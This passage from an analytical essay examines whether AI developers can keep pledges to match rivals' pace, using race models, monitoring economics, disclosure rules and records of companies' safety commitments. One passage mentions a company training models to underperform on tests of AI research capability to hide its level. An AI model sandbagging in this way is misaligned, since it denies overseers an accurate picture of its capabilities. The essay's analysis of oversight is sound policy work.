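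Rivals also could not tell why Anthropic was waiting. Amodei describes the delay as a costly choice in favour of safety. R&D World suspected at the time that a shortage of compute had also shaped the decision, and noted that Anthropic was already restricting how subscribers could use its existing models. Both explanations may be true. The reason matters to a developer deciding whether to reciprocate, because a company that is short of chips may well stop waiting once it has more. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, but nothing suggests that it stopped using the model internally, where it could help with research.

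The February date comes from Anthropic alone. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run it later postponed, and that nobody outside will see the day the run starts. A share prospectus is somewhat better evidence than an essay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Tech Trenches describes a study in which METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rival that had promised to match Anthropic's pace would get a much better estimate from this study than from satellites, but it still would not know whether to speed up by a third or triple its pace.

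### Disclosure before and after training

Laws could tell developers more about their rivals, but so far they mostly inform governments. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. It must also keep a record of the compute it used and provide this on request, but it need not publish the figure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Rivals can read only the published report.

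Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies disclose much more, and earlier. Before a large run, they could announce when it will start and end, how many operations it will take, and how capable they expect the model to be. They could make some details public and share others only with trusted bodies such as their own governments. Outsiders could then check the figures against each other and, for example, question a company that declared a small run but expected a great leap in capability.

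An announcement like this would greatly help a developer with a matching pledge, because it would give the developer advance notice of something it might otherwise detect months late. Belfield also argues that a 1 GW cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, so outsiders will increasingly be able to guess where such runs take place. That looks less certain now that sites of this size exist, because companies also need enormous amounts of compute to serve customers, and some owners rent their sites out.

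Belfield notes that companies have reasons not to disclose training dates. The dates reveal something about costs and release plans, and competitors might change their own plans to beat an announced date. He thinks wide benefits to society could justify disclosure anyway. But supporters of matching don't want competitors to hurry, so they would want to know when better information makes developers more careful and when it makes them race.

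### Why knowing the score can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI is safe with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

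A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels (up to a maximum of 1) are as follows:

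- If neither knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ / 2e.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e).
- If both know everything, the leader wins with s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

The last result shows how rivalry limits safety. Suppose the leader chooses s. Its rival can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ / e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. This limit rises with the size of the lead, and a team with almost no lead must take almost no precautions.

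Working through the formulas gives the chance of disaster for two examples:

| What the two teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In both cases, the danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team without that knowledge can expect that a small cut in safety probably won't change the result, because the teams are likely to be some distance apart. Once two teams learn that they are nearly level, a small cut may decide which of them wins. Other pairs learn that they are far apart and have less reason to cut safety, but this doesn't make up for the added danger in the close races.

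Learning about a rival can also lower the risk. In the example with more moderate enmity, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams that already know their own capability also learn each other's. Real developers know a lot about themselves, so this comparison is probably more relevant to them than the one with complete ignorance. The model therefore gives no general reason to keep rivals from learning each other's capability.

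It also leaves out what makes matching attractive, the chance to respond to a rival's earlier moves, because its teams race only once. In the repeated game described earlier, seeing a rival's moves sooner makes restraint easier to sustain. Both effects probably operate in practice, with deterrence stronger while there is plenty of time to respond and the danger of a close race greater near the end.

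A tight matching cap may create the close race that Armstrong and colleagues warn about. It stops the leader from building a lead that could allow extra precautions, and both sides know they are nearly level. If the cap covers only compute, each can still try to get ahead by skipping tests or safety research. A developer that caps its compute would do well to promise a minimum level of safety work too.

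### How decisive a small lead is

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck, so that a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. A race is more decisive the more a small lead improves those chances. Disclosure gives rivals less reason to cut corners if they discover that they are far apart, but more reason if they discover that they are close. The danger from close rivals tends to matter more when the race is highly decisive.

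Whether a developer in a close race gains by cutting precautions depends on how much the cut raises its chance of winning. Suppose two developers are level, both take full precautions, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one cuts its precautions so that a win has only a 90% chance of being safe, and its chance of winning rises to 60%, its chance of winning safely becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, so it gains from the cut. If its chance of winning rises only to 52.5%, its chance of winning safely falls to about 47%, and it does better to keep its precautions even though it knows the race is close.

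This applies fairly directly to matching pledges. As long as a lead of a few weeks means only a few weeks of better sales, developers can publish their compute and test scores without much danger. If fast recursive self-improvement made the same lead decisive, publishing those figures could set off a sprint. The effect also depends on which developers are being compared. Evidence that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's leading AI chips might reassure a US developer that it can safely slow down, whereas figures showing two US companies nearly level might have the opposite effect.

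### When transparency exposes a developer

The information discussed so far shows only who is ahead. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) considers information that helps a rival do harm. To trust an arms agreement, each state must see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack. If proving compliance takes more transparency than a state can safely allow, the two cannot make a deal, even when both would gain from one. In one of the paper's cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with enough access to find banned weapons could also learn a lot about how to strike the government hiding them.

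An AI developer has similar worries. Details of its buildings and power supply could help a saboteur, and details of its security could help a thief steal model weights. Belfield would therefore give these details in full only to trusted bodies such as governments. Inspections could also expose commercial secrets, because an inspector who can confirm that a company is not running a forbidden experiment may learn which experiments it is running.

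A matching pledge partly avoids this problem, since a developer can estimate its rival's level from public evidence without the rival's cooperation. But a rival that dislikes being watched can make the evidence worse, for example by spreading its chips over many small sites, renting under other companies' names, or delaying releases. And a developer that wants others to believe its own pledge still has to reveal something. Publishing a total, such as the number of operations in its largest run, would be safer than revealing where the run took place or how it worked. A rival could use the total for matching but would learn little that would help it steal or attack, though it may not believe the figure without an independent check.

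### Why monitoring has to improve

The quality of evidence that is sufficient at first may not be sufficient later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could close the same gap in 5.7 months.

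Deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and so costs more, when a follower could catch up with the leader sooner. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the price makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

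These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and an imagined scenario, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risks that concern Coe and Vaynman. The mechanism should still apply to a matching pledge that limits training or research but lets developers keep buying chips. At the start of Gan's pause, the nine-month-old estimates of developers' compute would have arrived three months before the follower could catch up. Two years later, they would have arrived more than three months after it had caught up.

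## Incentives that push a matching pledge upward or break it

Better monitoring would help developers apply a matching pledge accurately, but it would not guarantee restraint. If every frontier developer adopted a matching cap with no margin and could see its rivals' levels perfectly, nobody could advance under the cap once those behind had caught up with the leader. They would have halted progress at the frontier without negotiating a limit.

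A single developer that stays out of the pledge can undo the others' restraint. If the others have all stopped at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an outsider at 2 × 10²⁶ doubles its training compute every six months, it catches up in six months. After that it leads, the others may follow, and the frontier moves at the outsider's pace, however many developers have pledged. The restraint still holds the frontier still for six months, and perhaps longer if the outsider had been learning from the others. Axios describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap with US ones, so their developers are already plausible outsiders.

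Developers could tie their caps to the median rival instead of the strongest, since one outsider usually cannot move the median much. But the outsider would then keep pulling further ahead, which most people who want a conditional pledge are trying to avoid.

A positive margin creates a different problem because each developer's increase raises the other's limit. If two developers each allow themselves 10% more than the other and take turns, with one increase a month, the frontier doubles in a little over seven months, close to the usual doubling time of six months. With one increase every three months, doubling takes almost two years. A developer whose pledge includes a margin therefore needs to state how often it may use it.

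### How errors push the limit up

Even without a margin, developers can drift upward if they respond to errors in only one direction. Suppose they are all at a level of 100 and rely on the same public estimate of the frontier, which is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low. When it is too high, they all train up to 120. When it is too low, they stay at 100, because a company is unlikely to delete a model it has already paid for. The expected level after one round is

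0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100 = 110

The same thing happens in every later round, so the expected level grows by 10% each time. After four rounds it is about 46% higher than at the start (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), even though nobody has tried to race and the estimates were right on average. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the level hasn't moved at all and the same chance that it has slightly more than doubled.

Having more rivals makes this worse. A developer that makes a separate estimate for each of four equal rivals will overestimate at least one of them 15 times out of 16. If it caps itself at the highest estimate, its limit rises by almost 19% on average in the first round.

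A cautious developer could divide every estimate by 1.2 before applying it. It would then never exceed its rival's true level by mistake, but if the rival advanced to 120, the developer would have only an even chance of being allowed to follow. A developer that fears falling behind would rather risk exceeding its rival's level.

A matching pledge may work better if it limits a quantity that can come down again. A company can't untrain a model, but it can slow its pace or use fewer chips for research. If its limit falls after low estimates of its rivals as much as it rises after high ones, the expected change in the limit is zero.

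### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that became famous:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, which Richardson called fatigue. The constants g and h are each country's grievance. Arms settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, and grow without limit on both sides if kl is greater.

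When the two countries are identical, the stable level is g / (a − k). With g = 10 and a = 1, the level is 20 if the reaction strength k is 0.5, and 100 if k is 0.9. As k approaches 1, the level goes to infinity. If rivals already react almost as strongly as they tire, a small increase in how strongly they react can therefore raise the level a great deal.

If developers always use all the room a zero-margin matching pledge gives them, each moves towards the other's level, so k = a and g = 0. This is the boundary between stability and a runaway race. Once the developers are level, they stay there, whatever that level is, but any constant ambition to grow, however small, makes both rise forever. If each instead overestimates the other by 10% on average, k becomes 1.1a and growth is exponential. With a = 1 per round, growth is about 49% over four rounds, close to the 46% in the simpler example.

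Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Developers can stop to think, and a cap allows them to advance but doesn't require them to. The comparison fits best when a developer treats its cap as a target.

Faria and Martynyuk (2026) show in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* that if countries react too late, an otherwise stable pair starts to swing above and below its resting level instead of settling. For two identical countries, the threshold delay is π / (2(a + k)), or about 3.1 months if a is 0.3 and k is 0.2 per month. They also correct an earlier analysis that had made the threshold three times as long.

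Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace is impossible beyond the threshold, even if both sides want it, seems too strong for a matching pledge. In their equations, each side reacts late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. That is reasonable for data centres, which a company may order up to two years before they open. But if each developer knows its own level and is only slow to see its rival's, the pair stays stable whenever a is greater than k, no matter how long the delay. Slow monitoring is therefore more dangerous when developers also take a long time to change course.

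Surveys have found limited statistical evidence for stable equations of this type in real arms races. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his equations, but Smith points out that countries could have produced the same growth for domestic reasons or in response to a third country. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

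The same doubt applies to AI. Rivals' compute may grow in step because they are reacting to each other, or because they all have customers willing to pay for it. One developer's restraint would slow the others only to the extent that they are reacting. Smith also mentions an argument that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each addition makes the next more productive. AI that helps build AI could well be such a technology. There may then be two stable levels, one high and one low, and restraint might help keep rivals at the low one.

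### More rivals and a bigger prize

Three countries can be unstable together even if any two of them would be stable. Suppose each country's fatigue is a = 1 and its reaction to each rival is k = 0.6. Two identical countries settle down because a² = 1 is greater than k² = 0.36. If a third joins and each reacts to both others, the combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds the fatigue, and all three race. Before the First World War, Britain reacted to rivals in roughly this way. Its policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. A cap tied to only the strongest rival avoids adding rivals together, but it can still go wrong if a developer misjudges which rival is strongest.

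Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that companies race harder when they have more rivals, but derives this from what they gain by racing. In the paper's model, each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe caused by any company ruins them all. The company gets the whole benefit of its better odds but bears only part of the danger it creates.

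The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Companies | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

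These are not forecasts, because Gan assumes the figures for three racing companies, partly from an example by the AI Futures Project, and fits the model to them. How adding companies changes how hard each one races also depends on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of companies. If each company instead adds its own danger, they may race less hard as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

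A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not hold in this model, because any company could gain by speeding up again. In the three-company case, a small cut by one company doesn't change the others' choices, and a larger cut slows them only partly. But each company picks one research share for the entire takeoff period, so it cannot respond to what a rival does later. Gan's result therefore counts against an unconditional pledge more than against a matching pledge, because the main attraction of matching is the chance to respond.

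The incentive to race disappears if all the companies publish their capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some research private. Gan also notes that foreign rivals could read whatever the companies published.

### Looking behind or ahead

If a rival caps itself at your visible level, you gain by looking weaker than you are. A developer at 100 that appears to be at 80 can hold its rival to 80 and have a 25% lead. It might delay releases or, as the AI Futures Project warns, train its models to underperform on tests of how well they can do AI research. The group thinks auditors could usually catch such underperformance by training a model further on the tested tasks and having other AI systems review the company's research, but a rival outside the company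 can do neither.

Suspected concealment can also push the pledge upward, even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose two developers each suspect the other of hiding a fifth of its true level, so each multiplies the level it sees by 1.25. If they take turns moving up to their estimates, the frontier rises by 25% with every move. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep pacing.

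Companies also want to look strong, because they want customers and staff and because investors may punish a company that seems to be behind. But a boast about an unreleased model raises the limit for every rival with a matching cap. A developer that wants permission to go faster can also exaggerate its rival's lead. Under a matching cap, OpenAI would have had a reason to overstate Anthropic's capacity in its memo to investors.

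These distortions don't reliably cancel out. A company may hide the capability that worries its rivals most while advertising its sales and new data centres. Rivals would then underestimate its capability and overestimate its compute, so the effect would depend on which of the two the pledge measures.

### Moving effort to what the pledge leaves out

A developer can keep its pledge and still race in ways the pledge doesn't cover. The AI Futures Project proposed that companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, and found several ways to get around its own proposal. A company could stockpile training data before the rule began, pay another firm to generate and grade new data, or train on records of how customers used its models. The group would ban buying AI-generated data and training on customer data, and have auditors check compliance. A developer making a matching pledge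 could promise the same, but its rivals couldn't check unless it allowed outside inspection.

A pledge to match the share of compute a rival spends on research would not limit either company's total compute. In Gan's model, a company that cuts this share from 50% to 25% extends an 18-month takeoff to only 22.1 months. The delay is small partly because total compute keeps doubling every six months, and partly because compute has diminishing returns, with research needing four times as much to go twice as fast.

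Companies may also respond to a safety requirement by racing harder. When Gan makes all three companies raise the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share spent on capabilities research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but the faster race offsets part of the improvement. Gan thinks the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar gap because it audits safety but doesn't limit how fast companies go.

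A pledge about capability is harder to evade than one about compute, because gains from better data, longer reasoning and cleverer methods should all show up in what a model can do. The easiest way to evade it is to keep the best model inside the company, where it can help with research while the company's public score stays the same.

### A secret advance

Whether a developer can hide an advance long enough to gain from it matters more than exactly how long it can hide it. Gan's model of a verified pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind can be used to work this out.

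The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute and better models, and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. In the example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to learn, so the follower relies more and more on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a halted leader that is only six months ahead.

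If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, the gap is G and diffusion closes a fraction δ of it each month, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If the leader pauses, a follower that gets none of its progress from diffusion catches up in exactly the length of the original lead. A follower that initially gets 80% of its progress from diffusion takes about twice as long. A rival that depends on copying is therefore less dangerous to a paused leader than an equally close rival that does its own research.

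The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any time it needs to restart its own programme. The catch-up time shrinks as both countries add chips, falling to 8.6 months one year into the pause.

Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply or cheat, using the following payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
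| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. If the chance of this is q, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5

which means q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a cheat without being close to certain of catching it.

The countries have to pay for that monitoring, and each will spend at most 1.5, which is what it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys a 32% chance of detection within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that, monitoring the pause costs more than the pause is worth.

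| Version of the example | Shortest catch-up time the pause can tolerate | Pause supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both do matched safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months, but it catches up in 4.4 | Never |

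Under matched safety research, inspectors verify that the follower does as much safety work as the leader. Gan assumes that this lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. The pause becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring. The 31.8-month figure, unlike the others, does not mark a point where restraint fails. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

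If the follower has equal compute, the pause cannot start at the normal price of monitoring, but it could start at half that price. If the follower also has equal capability, a developer that cheated by advancing in secret would immediately take the lead. No amount of monitoring could prevent this, so a pause would work only if a short lead were worth little.

All of these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose, and the paper says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Reasonable people could choose other payoffs and get very different results. If an unanswered advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, for example, deterrence would need an 83% chance of timely detection.

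### When monitoring is weak

In Gan's model, countries have an agreement, pay for monitoring and receive only true reports. A matching pledge has none of these by default. If there is no chance of detection, each side does better by advancing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival advances, so both sides race.

Most pledges would fall in between. Public evidence costs a developer little, so the expense of monitoring wouldn't end its restraint, but it also can't easily get more evidence as the response window shrinks. Suppose satellites, leaks and model tests together have a 5% chance each month of exposing a secret advance. Over 12 months that gives a 46% chance of detection, which is enough for deterrence in Gan's example. After about 16 months of the pause it is no longer enough. Against a rival with equal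 compute, which needs only 4.4 months, the chance is 20%, too low from the start. If the monthly chance is 2%, deterrence fails from the start even against the weaker follower.

Deterrence at the 32% threshold also gives little protection against a developer that cheats anyway, perhaps because it values winning more than others think. That developer would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% over a 12-month window would require monitoring about six times as intensive.

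Gan suggests requiring faster detection as a pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. A developer could adopt the second idea by giving its matching pledge an expiry date and renewing the pledge only if it still expected to notice and answer a secret advance in time.

Detection deters cheating only if the threatened response is credible. In the payoffs above, a leader that discovers cheating would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than keep waiting for 0.6. But Gan's main scenario assumes much higher risks, with an 80% chance that a race from the start ends in catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to stay paused even after catching the follower, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the pause can then be sustained until month 10.4.

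This weakens the argument that people who fear a race most can be most optimistic about matching. That argument came from the repeated game, which assumes that both sides carry out their threats. But someone who thinks racing is likely to kill everyone may be unwilling to race, even if a rival already is. They might do better to look for a response short of racing, if one exists.

### If one lead ends the contest

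The threat of retaliation deters racing only while there is still something to win or lose. If two developers know that the fifth generation of models from now will decide their contest for good, neither has any later punishment to fear in that generation, so both race. Since they will race then whatever happens in the fourth generation, restraint in the fourth earns them nothing later, and they race in that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the present. This last-round problem arises if the final contest is a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, both could still prefer to hold back at the end.

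Real developers don't know which round will be the last, which helps sustain restraint. In the earlier repeated game, restraint survived a lag of six months when developers valued each month at 0.9 of the one before. If the contest also has a 10% chance of ending each month, that figure drops to 0.81 and restraint survives a lag of only three months. Restraint gets harder to sustain as the end seems closer.

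Accelerating progress has a similar effect. On the full-speed path in Gan's models, the first three months of an 18-month takeoff cover about 4% of the distance, and the last three cover about half. Noticing a rival's advance three months late would therefore matter far more near the end, when a developer might miss everything important. The AI Futures Project says that the United States could pace for a while and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but this depends on seeing the danger in time.

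Supporters of matching can reply that a lead may never be decisive, and Gan's own example partly supports them. If the leader pauses for the full 36 months and never responds to a cheating follower, the follower overtakes it. But when the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to learn from and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same point. The secret advance is therefore worth making only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it against the leader before the final milestone is reached.

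Companies race much harder when a lead is more decisive. Gan estimates that a company one year ahead of two equal rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. If a head start counted for half as much, the companies would spend 8% of their compute on capabilities research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it counted for twice as much, they would spend 95%. But Gan chose the size of the advantage from a head start to reproduce the assumed speed of the race, so these figures are not evidence of how decisive a lead really is.

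US and Chinese rivals have usually caught up within months so far, which supports the view that leads are temporary. Diffusion probably explains much of this, at least for Chinese developers. However, the 81% in Gan's model has not been measured directly. It comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted.

But all these leads came before AI could do most of the work of AI research. The best evidence of what happens afterwards would come from tracking whether the leader's advantage, measured in months, grows as its models take over more of that work. It would also help to know whether rivals still copy new methods as quickly once companies guard them more closely, and whether a shortage of chips for experiments slows a leader that has plenty of AI researchers. A gap that stays at a few months would not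 be entirely reassuring if capability rises faster, because each month of lead would then mean a larger difference in what the models can do.

Developers will act on their beliefs about the importance of being first before the evidence is in. Anthropic argues that the success of the transition to advanced AI depends partly on where companies build the most capable systems first, because the political systems there will shape the rules and norms. This is weaker than claiming that the first to arrive wins everything, and Anthropic has an interest in making the argument. But a company that believed even the weaker claim would be reluctant to let an authoritarian rival get there first, and could reasonably abandon a matching cap early if it doubted that it would detect the rival's progress in time.

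## What can bind a developer to its own pledge

A developer that could gain by racing will keep its pledge only if it would lose more by breaking it. Nobody else has signed a matching pledge, so that loss has to come from arrangements the developer made in advance or from laws that already apply to it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), described two ways for a government to make a promise or threat believable. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when it makes a public promise that voters will remember. Or it can sink costs by paying at once for something like a military build-up, whatever it does afterwards.

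The repeated game described earlier helps show why the difference matters. A developer gets 5 a month for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. Suppose its rival will hold back only if it believes the developer's pledge. Being believed then gets a sincere developer 3 instead of 1 that month, so it would give up as much as 2 to be believed. A developer that secretly plans to race gets 5 instead of 1, so it would give up as much as 4. The second developer would therefore match anything the sincere one was willing to give up, and the rival could not tell them apart.

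A penalty for breaking the pledge works better, because a sincere developer never pays it. If the penalty is F and the breach comes to light with probability q, cheating does not pay when

q × F > T − R

where T is the payoff for racing alone and R the payoff for joint restraint. Here T − R is 2, so with an even chance of discovery the penalty must be more than 4. If racing alone were worth 100, it would have to be more than 194.

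Fearon found that leaders generally do better by tying their hands, but that this raises the risk of war because they then find it hard to back down. A developer has a similar problem because it wants to be free to speed up if its rival races. The penalty should therefore apply when the developer breaks its pledge but not when it uses a legitimate exit, and someone other than the developer has to judge whether the rival is really racing.

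Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They added two categories from the political scientist Kai Quek. Instalment costs are ones the sender keeps incurring, for instance by submitting to regular audits. Reducible costs are ones the sender incurs at the start but can recover over time, depending on how it acts.

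One of CSET's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude, a sunk cost because it gave competitors time to win customers. The decision was evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in 2022, but it did not stop them from releasing a model in 2024 that they presented as better than GPT-4.

### What companies did after promising

Public statements are the easiest way for a company to bind itself, and there is now some evidence of how well they work. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own published documents, up to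 the end of 2024, showed it had met.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

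A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on each one, perhaps after six months.

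The White House commitments show that a pledge can require little of a company if its scope depends on rivals. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company that stayed behind the leaders would have had almost nothing to do. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

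In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after setting it up.

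Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. It was also a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that meant chips already running, and OpenAI's compute then quadrupled in each of the next two years, as Epoch AI estimates, the promised amount would have been only about 1% of the company's compute by the end of 2025. Because OpenAI published no running total, outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people inside the company talked to journalists.

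Companies have also interpreted their safety policies in their own favor. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards that did not clearly meet its own framework, and defended the release by calling the framework's wording ambiguous.

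Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. A matching cap would put similar pressure on estimates of a rival's compute or capability, because a company about to reach its limit would have a strong reason to find that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

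These cases come from a campaigning organisation that looks for failures, so they are poor evidence of how often companies keep their word. But they suggest that reputational damage alone is a weak penalty, particularly when the company can dispute what it promised.

### Boards and trusts

A company can give someone inside it the legal power to overrule management, but staff can make that power ruinous to use. OpenAI's non-profit board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, who co-wrote the CSET paper, was among the directors who lost their seats.

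Anthropic has divided control in a more complex way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to dismiss him. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

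This arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders equally from investors who want them to drop a pledge and investors who want them to keep one. The trust could enforce a matching pledge if its trustees thought the pledge served the company's mission. But the trustees could also conclude that the mission required Anthropic to break the pledge, and a rival that relied on it would have no say in that decision.

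### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator makes a breach more likely to be discovered. Under the plan Amodei proposed in September, evaluators would use their employee-like access to check whether the company is following its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He considers this the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

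Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety work with a new model, but the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities research. Someone who can read the research plans and talk to the staff is much more likely to spot misuse of this exemption than someone who sees only a published summary. Tech Trenches points out, however, that although the November essay says an evaluator could judge which work is for safety and which is for capabilities, it doesn't say that anyone will check that the 14 days are observed or publish a record of which jobs used the model.

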